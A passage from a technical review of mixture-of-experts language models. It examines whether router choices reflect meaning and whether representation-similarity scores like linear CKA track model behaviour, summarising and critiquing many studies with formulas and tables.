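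The principal components were nevertheless easier to predict from one layer to the next. In OLMoE, a linear prediction explained 79% of their variance in the following layer, compared with 50% for the router directions. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so large components tend to persist, but each layer's router uses different directions. Neighbouring layers can therefore have very similar hidden states while their routers respond to different information.

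Ye and colleagues seem to contradict this when they conclude that routers amplify the coordinates of the hidden state that are already large. In their six models, router weights tended to be largest for the coordinates with the largest average size, with a correlation of about 0.6. A simple classifier that used only the largest 2% of coordinates identified a token's top expert 31–78% of the time, depending on the model and layer, compared with 1–6% for a random 2%.

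The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a coordinate can be large on average but vary little between tokens, which gives it little influence on principal components. Ye and colleagues also predicted only the top expert, while Labzin and colleagues tried to recover all the selected ones. This difference matters because when Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick kept only the 1,200 largest of 2,048 directions, the top expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens. Small directions probably matter most for experts near the cutoff, where the differences between logits are small.

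The blind part of the hidden state can't influence the current router, but it is correlated with the part that does. Ye and colleagues could predict the top expert from the blind part about 67% of the time. Routing and hidden states can therefore look similar partly because of information that the router doesn't use.

Linear CKA gives these small directions little weight. Suppose λ_i is the variance of the hidden states along principal direction i, and the router multiplies differences along it by a_i. The logits then have a variance of λ_i · a_i² from that direction. If the router keeps the directions at right angles, the variance formula for CKA gives

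CKA = Σ λ_i² · a_i² / (√Σλ_i² · √Σ λ_i² · a_i⁴)

Every sum squares a direction's variance, so a direction with a hundredth of another's variance needs a very large a_i to have much effect on the numerator. If two directions have variances of 100 and 1, and the router multiplies them by 0.1 and 2, the logits have variances of 1 and 4. The second direction then accounts for 80% of the variance in the logits but only 1% of the variance in the hidden states, and CKA between the hidden states and the logits is 0.25.

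If that small direction matches the semantic reference exactly, linear CKA with the reference is 0.01 for the hidden states and 0.97 for the logits. A random router would score about as low as the hidden states, because it wouldn't single out the small direction. The trained router in this example has extracted nearly all the semantic structure, which is why its CKA with the hidden states is low.

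## Do inputs with similar meaning take similar routes?

Inputs with similar meaning usually take similar routes, but wording, format and the writer's style also affect the route, sometimes as much as meaning does. Most of the evidence comes from counting shared experts or clustering tokens, rather than from linear CKA, neighbour overlap or trustworthiness, and the studies differ widely in what they count as similar meaning.

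### One word in two senses

Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, extend their word-sense test to six models from the DeepSeek, Mixtral and Llama 4 families. They use 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "carry" in a sentence about camping gear and in one about sound carrying over water. For each sentence, they prompt the model to define the word in context. The prompt includes the start of the answer, stopping at the word itself. At every layer, they count the experts selected for both prompts in a pair.

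Some experts will match by chance, and more so in models with few experts. The team corrects for this with

corrected overlap = (o − m²/E) / (m − m²/E)

where o is the number of shared experts and m²/E is the number expected if the model picked experts uniformly at random. DeepSeek-R1 selects 8 of 256 experts, so chance is 0.25, and two prompts that share four experts score 3.75/7.75, or 0.48. The chance level is too low for a model that uses some experts much more than others. But this affects both kinds of pair, so it can't explain a difference between them.

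In all six models, overlap was higher when the word had the same sense in both inputs (p < 0.001, averaged over layers). The differences were small, at most roughly 0.06. In DeepSeek-R1, a difference of 0.06 would mean that a pair shared about half an expert more out of eight in an average layer. Even pairs with different senses had a corrected overlap of around 0.4 or more in most layers, presumably because the word and the prompt were the same.

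A second experiment keeps the rest of the sentence the same but replaces the word with one that is close in meaning or one that is more distant. In a sentence about a "glorious" show, the close substitute is "splendid" and the distant one is "notable". In all six models, the original word shared more experts with the close substitute than with the distant one (p < 0.0001). Both substitutes are spelled differently from the original, so the router can't be responding only to spelling.

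Neither experiment isolates meaning completely. Sentences that use a word in the same sense also tend to be about similar subjects, so the first experiment may partly measure topic. In the second, a poor substitute may also be a rarer word or take up more tokens, and the researchers don't describe matching substitutes for frequency or token count.

The differences were largest in the middle layers and generally larger in bigger models, although Llama-4-Scout showed a pronounced effect for its size. We can't conclude from six models in three families that size is the cause, since the models also differ in training and number of experts. *Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2026) gives a reason to doubt it. Using sparse autoencoders, networks that split a hidden state into many features of which only a few are active at once, it found that specialisation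 did not move steadily in one direction during training or keep growing as the model improved.

### Code, mathematics, stories and facts

Much larger differences appear when the inputs are different kinds of text. Avinash gave OLMoE-1B-7B 80 prompts, 20 each for code, mathematics, stories and factual questions, and let it generate 32 tokens for each. The cosine similarity of expert usage averaged 0.84 for two prompts in the same category and 0.62 for two in different categories, a large gap of 1.44 standard deviations. A simple classifier given only the usage frequencies identified the category of 74 of the 80 prompts, while guessing would get about 20 right.

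Avinash compares these results with two baselines. One randomly permutes the expert assignments within each layer, and the other replaces the router's choices with uniformly random ones, to imitate a router that only balances load. Similarity was higher than the load-balancing baseline within categories and lower across them. He takes this as evidence that balancing alone can't explain the pattern.

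That conclusion is right, but the position of the baseline means little because it depends on the length of the text. If a router picks experts at random, two texts of T tokens have an expected cosine similarity of about

T / (T + E/m − 1)

For OLMoE, with 8 of 64 experts active, this is T/(T + 7), or 0.82 for 32 tokens and 0.99 for 1,000. With long enough texts, prompts in the same category would fall below the baseline too, even if routing depended on the task just as strongly. The difference between 0.84 and 0.62 is better evidence, because both numbers come from real routes.

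It's less clear that the difference in routes reflects meaning. Code, equations and stories also differ in vocabulary, punctuation and layout, so a program that counted brackets could probably classify many of these prompts. The study doesn't test whether routes reflect similarity within a category, for example whether two prompts about sorting a list have more similar routes than a prompt about sorting and one about web pages.

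How often each expert is used varies much less between kinds of text than the classifier's accuracy suggests. Lasy and colleagues report that experts receive tokens from the different parts of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, in roughly the proportions in which those parts occur. Avinash's classifier can still be accurate because it used 1,024 frequencies, and many small differences can add up to a reliable signal.

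### Do shared routes imply shared meaning?

Avinash and Olson and colleagues start from inputs with similar meanings and check whether their routes are similar, which is the direction continuity measures. Ye and colleagues work from routes to meanings, which is the direction trustworthiness measures. They took about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish and recorded each token's path through gpt-oss-20b, defined as its top expert in each of layers 8 to 16. With 32 experts in each of these nine layers, about 35 trillion paths are possible. They then examined tokens with identical paths.

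Some of these groups contain words with related meanings in different languages. One contains "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. Another contains "cholesterol", "sugar", the Spanish word for fat and the Chinese term for blood lipids. Spelling can't explain these matches. The same token can also take different paths when its function changes. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, colons followed visibly different paths depending on whether they marked a type in Python code, introduced a list or separated hours from minutes.

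These examples show that routes can follow meaning across languages, but not how often they do. Ye and colleagues don't report what fraction of tokens share a path with a different word of similar meaning. Even if every group were coherent, "overseas" could be spread over hundreds of paths, most of which contain none of its translations. Trustworthiness would then be high, but continuity could be low.

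Their more systematic test, which clusters tokens separately by the visible and blind parts of the hidden state, has a different weakness. An automated judge found at least 95% of the clusters interpretable for both parts, even though a sample of ten tokens from a blind-part cluster contained only 1.1 different tokens on average. So "interpretable" is a very easy standard to meet, and the evidence is instead the greater variety of tokens in the visible part's clusters.

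Single experts are far less coherent than paths. Lasy and colleagues had one language model describe when each expert is active and another use the description to predict where the expert is active in new text. The average F1 score, which penalises missed cases and false alarms, was 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE-1B-7B. Always predicting "active" would score 0.26, and looking up each expert's most common tokens scored 0.30 and 0.34. The descriptions are therefore informative, but many cover unrelated subjects, such as one for an expert that handles both C/C++ preprocessor directives and herbs and spices.

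Two tokens that share one expert may therefore have nothing in common. They are much more likely to be related if they share their top expert in nine successive layers, because subjects that one layer sends to the same expert can be separated in the next. This is a good reason to test routing vectors joined across layers as well as single layers, despite the risk that a few layers dominate the joined score.

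### Routing weights as text embeddings

If similar texts take similar routes, routing weights should work as embeddings. Li and Zhou tested this and found a rank correlation of about 0.61 with human similarity ratings, so the weights do work to some extent, at least when the prompt asks for a one-word summary.

Li and Zhou also compared routing weights with the model's hidden states. They grouped the same texts into clusters by each and found an adjusted mutual information of 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 means identical clusters. They then measured the similarity of 6,216 sentence pairs under nine different prompts and correlated the results:

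| Comparison | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Routing weights under two different prompts | 0.63 |
| Hidden states under two different prompts | 0.52 |
| Routing weights and hidden states | 0.51 |

They conclude that routing weights are more robust to the choice of prompt and that the two kinds of embedding capture "largely unrelated" aspects of the data. The second conclusion is too strong, because a correlation of 0.51 is substantial and almost the same as the correlation between hidden states under two different prompts.

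The robustness of the routing weights to different prompts is also ambiguous. The prompts ask about different properties of a sentence, including its sentiment, tone and grammatical structure. An embedding that reflected the question should change when the question changes from sentiment to grammar. The stability of the routing weights could therefore mean that they capture something general about the sentence, or that they respond less to the instruction.

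Adding a weighted routing similarity to the hidden-state similarity gave better results than hidden states alone on all six types of task that Li and Zhou tested with DeepSeekMoE-16B. They infer that routing contains information that the hidden state lacks. This can't be true within a layer, because the router calculates its weights from the hidden state. But their hidden-state embedding comes only from the last layer, whereas the routing embedding combines all the MoE layers, so the improvement may come from the earlier layers. Ye and colleagues suggest instead that routing helps because it removes surface features such as the exact token. Comparing routing weights with hidden states from the same layers would help distinguish these explanations.

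### The same problem by different writers

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick provide the most quoted evidence against semantic routing. They ran three MoE models on solutions that 60 language models had written to 30 problems from a mathematics competition. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that accounts for 80% of expert use, and compared the sets with the Jaccard index.

Solutions to the same problem by different writers overlapped by about 60%, as did solutions to different problems by the same writer. Two solutions to the same problem by the same writer overlapped much more. The paper treats these results as contradicting the expectation that solutions to the same problem should use the same experts.

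But the problem also affects routing. If the writer stays the same and only the problem changes, overlap falls to about 60%. It falls by about the same amount if only the writer changes. The writer's style therefore matters roughly as much as the choice of problem, at least among competition problems, which are all fairly similar. The study doesn't include pairs in which both differ. If those pairs had an overlap of, say, 50%, that would mean a shared problem still brings different writers' routes closer together.

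The 60% figure is also hard to interpret without the sizes of the sets. If each set were a random three quarters of the experts, the Jaccard index would average about 0.75/(2 − 0.75) = 0.60, so 60% would be no more than chance. If each set contained only a quarter of the experts, chance would be about 0.14 and 60% would be strong agreement. A sentence encoder's similarity scores for the same solutions would also help, because two writers can use different methods, notation and amounts of explanation.

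### Prompts and answers

In its last layers, gpt-oss-20b routed an exam question and a passage about Wimbledon almost identically. This is a clearer failure, since hardly any standard of meaning would group those texts together. But as the model generated its answer to the exam question, its expert use became less similar to that for the Wimbledon passage.

Several observations fit the explanation that the late layers were already preparing the start of the answer. The effect was weaker without the chat template, the fixed text that surrounds a user's message. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also found no comparable effect in ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B-PT, an instruction-tuned model that doesn't produce a reasoning chain. In other models, they brought unrelated texts closer together by repeating each text up to 12 times, which strengthens the direction that its hidden states share.

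Routes during the prompt can also fail to predict routes during the answer. In Ling-mini, pairs of related requests, such as requests to solve the same mathematics problem in two languages, had nearly identical expert use until generation began. After that, some pairs stayed similar and others diverged sharply. The initial similarity isn't surprising for requests that share most of their words, but a study of prompts alone may miss most of the differences. Prompt tokens and generated tokens should therefore be scored separately.

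Context influences routing more in later layers. When the same researchers put the word "apple" in an everyday text and in a text about coding, gpt-oss-20b used many of the same experts for both in the first layer and fewer in later ones. Routes in early layers may therefore match mostly because the words are identical, and routes in the last layers may converge because the model is about to give the same answer. So the middle layers seem the best place to look for meaning in a model like this one.

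### Does position decide the route?

In *On the Spatial Structure of Mixture-of-Experts in Transformers*, Bershatsky and Oseledets (2025) argue that routers use a token's position as well as its meaning. They trained a classifier about as simple as a router to predict a token's position in a 256-token sequence from the representations at OLMoE's first MoE layer.

| Task | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
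| Odd or even position | 49.9% | 50% |
| First or second half | 91.7% | 50% |
| Which quarter | 75.9% | 25% |
| Which sixteenth | 41.8% | 6.3% |
| Exact position | 3.6% | 0.4% |

So a router could easily tell early tokens from late ones. But Bershatsky and Oseledets trained a new classifier, so their result shows that the information is available, not that OLMoE's own router uses it. The result is also compatible with Ye and colleagues' finding that position is mostly in the blind part of the hidden state. That imbalance is smaller in the earliest layers, and the classifier was run on the first layer.

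They also report that nearby tokens use the same expert more often than random selection would produce, especially in the middle layers, and interpret this as spatial structure. But nearby tokens usually belong to the same sentence and topic, so a router that used only meaning would produce the same pattern. Comparing tokens at the same position in unrelated texts would separate the effects of position and meaning, but neither study does this.

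### One model, several sets of neighbours

In *Grouped Mixture-of-Experts*, linear CKA between the four groups in a layer averaged 0.816 for router inputs, 0.365 for router weights and 0.092 for expert outputs. The arrangement of tokens is therefore similar across groups in the router inputs but very different in the expert outputs.

The paper lists neighbours for seven words. These are four of them, with the last translated from Chinese:

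| Word | Router 0 | Router 1 | Router 2 | Router 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| number | kinds, types, amount | series, parts, pieces | two, three, thousands | rate, average, value |
| new | old, previous, fresh | real, best, perfect | build, built, create | changing, change, reform |
| language | word, name, term | text, music, letters | culture, history, religion | nature, mental, ideas |
| economy | matter, atmosphere, region | market economy, history, life | social benefits, management standards, economic benefits | economic development, resources, land resources |

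Most of the lists make sense, but in different ways. For "number", one router's neighbours are actual numbers and another's are statistical quantities. "Old" is a neighbour of "new" because the words appear in similar contexts, although they are opposites. Some lists are harder to defend, such as "matter", "atmosphere" and "region" for "economy". For each of the seven words, no neighbour appears on more than one router's list, so if these are the closest three, the neighbour overlap between any two routers is 0.

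Comparing each router with a single semantic reference would underrate a model whose routers preserve different aspects of meaning. Suppose meaning consists of four independent aspects with equal weight in the reference, and each of four routers preserves a different one perfectly. Each router then has a linear CKA of 1/√4, or 0.50, with the reference, and any two routers have a CKA of 0 with each other. Joining the four routing matrices gives a CKA of 1 with the reference. Testing one router at a time would make half the structure seem missing, even though the routers together preserve all of it.

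The reported scores don't show that the real routers divide up meaning like this, because they compare the routers only with one another and not with a semantic reference. Part of the drop from 0.816 to 0.365 would also occur without specialisation. By the same reasoning as for a single random router, the logits of two random routers that read identical inputs have a CKA of about 1/(1 + (p + 1)/E), where p is the participation ratio of the inputs and E is the number of experts in each group. With p = 200 and E = 384, this is 0.66, and keeping only 12 weights per token would probably lower it further. Repeating the comparison with random routers would show how much of the drop is due to training.

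Even without separate groups of experts, an ordinary MoE model may have different neighbourhoods in different layers. Ye and colleagues could predict a token's top expert with about 99% accuracy from the router's input in that layer, but the same input predicted the next layer's top expert only about 35% of the time.

### Which standard of meaning?

The effect sizes in these studies can't be ranked, because a difference of 0.06 in corrected overlap and one of 1.44 standard deviations in cosine similarity measure different things. Effect size also depends on how strict each test is. Comparing senses of the same word keeps the spelling constant, so the effect is small but fairly easy to attribute to meaning. Comparing inputs by task label lets almost everything vary with the category, which produces a large effect with many possible causes.

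Features from sparse autoencoders offer finer distinctions than labels, but they come from the same hidden states that the router takes as input, so some agreement with the routing is built in. The features can also be less semantic than they seem. Olson and colleagues examined a feature in DeepSeek-R1 that was active on "Wait", "probably" and "attempt" while the model worked on a simulated science task, and concluded that certain experts specialise in patterns of reasoning such as doubt. But the feature was also active on "output" and "3". Experts 81 and 89 were among the most frequent both for "Wait" and for every word listed under a separate feature for "hypothesis". DeepSeek-R1 may have used these experts often throughout the task, and the study gives no overall frequencies to rule this out.

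Human judgements are independent of the model, but the only routing study here that uses them to describe a router in detail is about images. In *Beyond Routing*, Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026) trained small image models with 4, 8 or 16 experts and tested them on pictures of 1,854 objects. They described the objects using 66 dimensions of similarity, such as "animal-related" and "metallic", that other researchers had derived from about 4.7 million of people's odd-one-out choices. In a model with four experts, these dimensions explained 42–54% of the variance in each expert's router logit. That is a considerable share, but the study doesn't compare it with the share explained in a random router.

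The same dimensions explained only 13–20% of the variance in how strongly the experts themselves responded. One expert seemed to respond most to deer, but when the researchers tested it on the more varied pictures, it responded most to grainy textures. With only ten image categories, they could easily have mistaken a response to texture for a response to an animal. Language studies with four task categories run the same risk.

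None of these studies reports linear CKA, neighbour consistency and trustworthiness together for a router. *Grouped Mixture-of-Experts* comes closest, with CKA and lists of neighbours, but it doesn't calculate trustworthiness or compare the routing with an outside embedding. The existing evidence can therefore establish that meaning affects routes, but not how many of a text's nearest neighbours in meaning are also its neighbours in routing, or how distant in meaning its other routing neighbours are.

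## Does a high score show that the model uses the structure?

A high score shows that routing arranges inputs much as the semantic reference does, but not that this arrangement affects what the model writes. Suppose a layer rescales the routing weights of its selected experts to sum to one, and someone replaces all its experts with copies of a single expert. The router still sends baking and cycling sentences to different experts, so linear CKA, neighbour overlap and trustworthiness don't change for that layer. But every expert now does the same calculation, so the layer's output no longer depends on the route.

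Finding out whether a model uses the structure takes an experiment. Some researchers have changed a network's similarity scores while keeping its behaviour fixed, and others have changed the routing and measured the effect on the output.

### Large changes in CKA that leave behaviour alone

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved how far linear CKA falls when some inputs move and the rest stay in place. Take a centred representation and a copy in which one group of inputs has shifted by the same vector. Let ρ be the share of inputs that stayed, m the average position of those inputs before the shift, and p the participation ratio of the original. As the shift grows, CKA between the original and the copy approaches

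ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖m‖² / (average squared length of the rows) · √p

If a single token of average length moves far away and the other n − 1 keep their relative positions, CKA approaches √p/(n − 1), where p is the participation ratio. For 10,000 tokens and a participation ratio of 20, that is about 0.0004, the same as the chance level from shuffling, even though only one token moved. Neighbour overlap would typically stay above 0.999, because moving one token changes only its own neighbour list and the few lists that included it.

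With these numbers, the token would have to be about 60 times as far from the average as a typical token to halve CKA. Normalisation before the router makes this unlikely for logits, but it can happen in raw hidden states, where first tokens can have extreme values.

A larger group can lower CKA by moving a much shorter distance. Davari and colleagues took an image classifier's representations of 10,000 pictures just before the output layer and moved one class in a direction that didn't cross the boundaries between classes. CKA with the original soon dropped to almost 0, yet one linear classifier could still sort both versions with over 90% accuracy. The size of the drop depends on how much of the variance the group already explained. If the cycling sentences moved arbitrarily far from the baking sentences, CKA with their original positions would fall only to 0.94, because the gap between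 the topics already accounts for most of the variance.

Another of their experiments is less convincing. They sampled 10,000 points from each of two adjacent cubes in 1,000 dimensions and moved the cubes apart. Linear CKA fell below 0.2, and they describe local geometry as entirely preserved. It was preserved within each cube, but in so many dimensions roughly a third of a point's ten nearest neighbours would initially be in the other cube, so neighbour overlap would also fall, to about 0.7. CKA with a narrow RBF kernel did not change, but only because hardly any two points were close enough to count as similar, so both Gram matrices were almost purely diagonal.

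Router logits can also change without affecting the output. A softmax cancels any constant added to all the logits, and in a layer that rescales the selected weights, the logits of unselected experts can take any values below the cutoff. With m = 2, the logit vectors (2, 1, 0, −1) and (2, 1, −5, 0.9) are more than 5 apart, but both give weights of 0.73 and 0.27 to the same two experts. A score on the full logits therefore partly measures differences that don't affect the output.

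Davari and colleagues also trained networks to produce CKA maps of their choosing. A CKA map is a table of scores between every pair of layers in a network, and researchers often use it to describe how a network processes its inputs. The team trained an existing image classifier further, penalising differences between its map and a target map and between its outputs and the original ones. They could make all the layers look similar or all look different, and they produced maps in the shapes of a Christmas tree, a carrot and a sword. The original network's accuracy was 85.9%, and the altered networks scored between 85.3% and 85.7% in all these linear CKA experiments. In a network whose layers they had made more similar, they found that training had moved part of one class away from everything else, much as in their theorem.

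They say they don't mean to cast doubt on linear CKA in general, and that some of these changes may not occur in many applications. This is fair, since people don't normally train routers to produce a chosen CKA result. The risk is greater for models whose training history is unknown, including many of the open models in routing studies.

### Same predictions, different neighbours

Changing a CKA map required extra training on the whole training set. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, made much smaller changes to a network's weights and searched systematically for the ones that don't affect its outputs. They measure how far the outputs have drifted with

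drift = ½ · average of ‖new output − original output‖²

The drift is zero for the original network, and a small weight change δ raises it by about ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Large networks have many directions in which this quantity is almost zero. The method takes a small step along those directions, choosing the step that lowers CKA most, then corrects any remaining drift with a few steps of ordinary training and repeats.

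They applied it to ViT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million parameters. They lowered the highest CKA between any layer of the new network and any layer of the original, while holding the outputs nearly fixed on 512 photographs. The weights changed by only 1.3%, and accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, dropped by less than one percentage point. The new network ended up less similar to the original than an untrained network or any of seven other trained models was. Neighbour overlap at k = 10 also fell, although the search hadn't targeted it.

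Low CKA could simply reflect damage, so the team added random noise to the original weights until accuracy fell by the same amount. CKA stayed above 0.98. The networks found by the search also tended to fail on the same pictures as the original. They agreed with it about as much as, or more than, networks whose last stage of training the researchers had repeated with a different random seed.

Steering neighbour overlap directly also worked, but less well. The overlap fell below that of every other trained model, but not below that of an untrained one. The steered networks made the same prediction as the original on about 85% of ordinary ImageNet pictures and about 60% of sketches, so they agreed with it less often than networks whose last stage of training was repeated. The team warns that the settings they used, rather than the score itself, may be the cause, because holding the outputs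 fixed on more pictures preserved behaviour better.

The search can also raise a CKA score while changing few of the model's predictions. Huang and colleagues used it to make ViT-S more similar to ViT-B, a larger model, while trying to preserve ViT-S's outputs on 256 photographs. CKA between the two models, averaged over 13 depths, rose from 0.78 to 0.96. ViT-S kept 96% of its predictions on those photographs and about 90% on 5,000 new ones.

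The team could also adjust a model's agreement with an outside reference. Brain-Score measures how well a model's features predict recordings from monkeys' brains. For one leading model, the team moved this score between 0.618 and 0.719 while preserving at least 94% of its top predictions. Routing studies use sentence embeddings as their outside reference, so a modest difference between two routers' scores may not reflect any difference in how well their models work.

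None of these networks contained a router, and Huang and colleagues found them by deliberate search. Ordinary training may produce a much narrower range of solutions, in which case scores could still track behaviour among models trained that way.

### How well do scores track behaviour in trained models?

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, proposed that a good measure should respond to changes that affect a model's behaviour and ignore changes that don't. They deleted components from the last layer of BERT, an early language model, starting with the smallest. They then tested how well a simple classifier could tell positive from negative film reviews using what was left. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the typical difference between two BERT models trained from different random seeds.

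CKA did not pass this threshold until 97% of the components had been removed, when the classifier's accuracy had dropped from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). Orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap, passed it at about 85%, when accuracy was 70%. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), a version of CCA that gives more weight to directions important to the representation, passed it at about 55%, when accuracy was 75%.

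But a measure may be sensitive to small components only because it is sensitive to every difference. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one BERT model was more similar to every other layer of that model than to layer 7 of another BERT model. Ding and colleagues therefore also tested many models at once. In each test, they took the most accurate model or layer as a reference and calculated the rank correlation between the others' distance from it and how much less accurate they were.

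| What varied | Task | Linear CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and training seed | Film reviews | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Components deleted and training seed | Film reviews | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentences designed to defeat a common shortcut | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numbers | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

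Linear CKA did best when layers differed greatly and worst when the differences were in small components. On the last two tasks, no measure tracked accuracy well. ReSi, a later and larger benchmark of similarity measures, also found that no measure was best in all cases. Ding and colleagues didn't test neighbour overlap or trustworthiness, so their results don't show whether those scores track behaviour better.

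### Stitching two networks together

Model stitching tests function more directly, because it measures how well two networks perform when joined. Csiszárik and colleagues used it to join two image networks with a trainable layer. Stitching can succeed even when CKA is almost 0. If a group of inputs has shifted in a direction that the second network doesn't need, the connecting layer can discard that direction.

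However, a stitched network can work well even when the two networks it joins process pictures differently. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) cites work in which networks trained to rely on different visual cues stitched together successfully. The connecting layer had learned to pass on whatever the second network could use.

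Their solution is to train the connecting layer on artificial pictures. For each real picture, they start from random noise and adjust it until the first network represents the result almost exactly as it represents the real picture. If the second network relies on cues that the first doesn't use, it may represent the two pictures very differently, and a connecting layer trained on the artificial pictures should then do badly on real ones. The test revealed differences that ordinary stitching had missed, including some between networks trained to resist deliberately misleading inputs and networks without that training.

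Researchers could run a similar experiment on routers. They would process each token with the experts chosen for its nearest neighbour in meaning, then with the experts chosen for a random token, and compare how much prediction error increases. If the neighbour's experts increased it much less, similar inputs would have interchangeable routes, which no similarity score can establish. The random token's route should differ from the original by as many experts as the neighbour's does. Otherwise, the neighbour's route could increase error less just because it shares more experts with the original.

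### Can a score be right about geometry and silent about behaviour?

One reply to this criticism is that a representation score doesn't have to predict behaviour. When a single token moves far from the others, most of the variance lies in a new direction, and linear CKA correctly reflects this. If the question is how a router arranges its inputs, it doesn't matter whether another router could arrange them differently and produce the same text.

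Ding and colleagues make a related argument for such scores, that any set of behavioural tests is limited and a difference in geometry can point to a behaviour nobody has tested yet. They found models with similar accuracy on familiar data but widely different accuracy on unfamiliar data, and the similarity measures partly detected this difference from the familiar data alone. Huang and colleagues report a similar result for small networks that had to remember three bits. A network they had steered to a low CKA did the task as well as the original but recovered less well when they disturbed its internal state.

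I find this reply convincing for claims about arrangement. A paper can say that a router places sentences about baking close together without showing that the model benefits. But the reply doesn't support the claim that a model relies on its semantic routing, and papers often move from the first claim to the second without new evidence.

### Interfering with the routing

Experiments that change part of the routing and measure the effect on the output come closer to testing whether the model uses the structure. Ahrac and colleagues asked whether experts rely on the same information that the router uses to choose them. They left OLMoE's routes and weights unchanged, but removed the component of each selected expert's input that points along that expert's row of the router matrix. For comparison, they removed the input's components along 32 other directions that the expert's weights respond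 to.

In 15 of the 16 layers, removing the router's direction raised the prediction loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing the median comparison direction. In layer 13, removing it slightly improved predictions. The absolute effects were mostly small, with perplexity changing by less than 4% in 13 layers. The largest rise was 19%, in layer 15, where removing the median comparison direction raised perplexity by 12%. Layer 14 was the only layer where removing the router's direction did more harm than removing any of the other 32 directions.

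This is good evidence that experts usually make some use of the information behind their selection, but the comparison is biased towards that result. A token goes to an expert because its hidden state has a large component along the expert's row, so removing that component tends to remove more of the input than removing another component would. The rows may also share a large component, as in the model that Ahrac and colleagues trained with a balancing loss. Removing a different expert's row would show whether the effect is specific to the chosen expert. The experiment also doesn't show that the information concerns meaning.

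Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) connected individual experts with meaning in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*. They built a small language model with about 80 million parameters and 1,024 very simple experts per layer. Each expert responds to one direction in the hidden state and adds one fixed direction to the output, so the researchers could look up which words it makes more likely. One expert made words such as "before", "after" and "earlier" more likely.

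They then pushed the routing towards this expert. Over 44 prompts, the probability of words about time rose by a median of 321%, rising on all but one. For an expert associated with places, the median increase was 56% over 39 prompts. Blocking the time expert lowered the probability of time words by 34%, and blocking the place expert lowered that of place words by 23%. But blocking the experts for numbers and for connecting words such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the model rarely selected them on the test prompts.

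The large steering effects can't be attributed to single experts, because steering changes the scores of all the experts in the layer. Comparing the effect of blocking a chosen expert with that of blocking a random one is also too easy a test, since only 12 of the 1,024 experts in a layer are active for each token and blocking an inactive expert does nothing. The strongest evidence comes from rewriting the output of the place expert alone, which cut the probability of place words by 46% and left control prompts unchanged. So a route can carry meaning that affects the output, at least in a model with such simple experts, though only about 15% of that model's experts had a single clear theme.

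### A large routing weight can have little effect

Similarity scores often use routing weights. Javadov tested whether these weights measure importance, using a model with 0.6 billion parameters whose layers take a learned mixture of earlier outputs. He grouped those outputs into four sources, removed one source at a time and rescaled the remaining weights to keep the same total. The model had to look up a value in a short list and choose it from four options. The table gives the average weight of each source and how far the log-probability of the right answer fell without it, separately for attention and feed-forward steps.

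| Source removed | Attention: weight | Attention: fall | Feed-forward: weight | Feed-forward: fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 6.38 |
| Most recent completed block | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Older blocks | 0.37 | 1.89 | 0.08 | −0.19 |
| Current block | 0.34 | 2.44 | 0.60 | 1.25 |

In the feed-forward steps, the current block had more than twice the weight of the token embeddings, but removing it did only a fifth as much harm as removing the embeddings. The most recent completed block received 9–10% of the weight, and removing it had almost no measurable effect. A source can have a large weight and little influence if other sources contain the same information or if later layers don't use what it adds.

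Part of the mismatch may come from the measurements. Javadov averaged the weights only at the final token of correctly answered prompts, but the removals weren't limited to that token. The study also covers only one trained model and 200 artificial prompts, of which the model answered 54% correctly. Still, the same caution applies to MoE routing weights, because a selected expert's influence depends on the size and usefulness of its output as well as its weight.

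He also ran an ordinary model through the same code with a fixed set of mixing weights. The program recorded these weights as routing, but they were identical for every input. Linear CKA is undefined for such a matrix, because centring turns every entry into zero.

### Overlapping experts can still be useful

Two experts that receive similar inputs may be redundant. In *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, Tian, Xu and Li (2026) tested this idea in several open MoE models. For each expert, they found the 128 directions that best describe the hidden states sent to it. They compared the distance between different experts' sets of directions with the variation inside each expert's own set. Over 18 layers in six models, the median ratio was 0.97, so two experts' inputs differed about as much from each other as parts of one expert's inputs did.

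Routing was still selective. In all 18 layers, a token's actual experts described its hidden state better than a comparable set of other experts did. The unexplained part was typically about 28% larger with the other set. But much of what the selected experts described overlapped. In OLMoE, Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE, each additional expert fit better than the best unselected one, but its advantage was smaller alongside the token's actual experts than alongside alternatives. This held in all 39 comparisons.

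Predictions improved in 24 of 39 comparisons when Tian and colleagues kept the routes fixed and added back the later experts, which seem to contribute little by that geometric measure. The other 15 comparisons were inconclusive. A model trained with several experts might do worse without them only because its later layers were trained on their output, so the team also trained models from scratch. Those with two active experts did better than those with one for all three random seeds.

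Experts that receive similar inputs can do different things with them. Likewise, two texts with almost identical routing vectors may differ in the one expert that matters most for the answer, and a high neighbour overlap would not reveal this difference.

### Training routers to follow meaning

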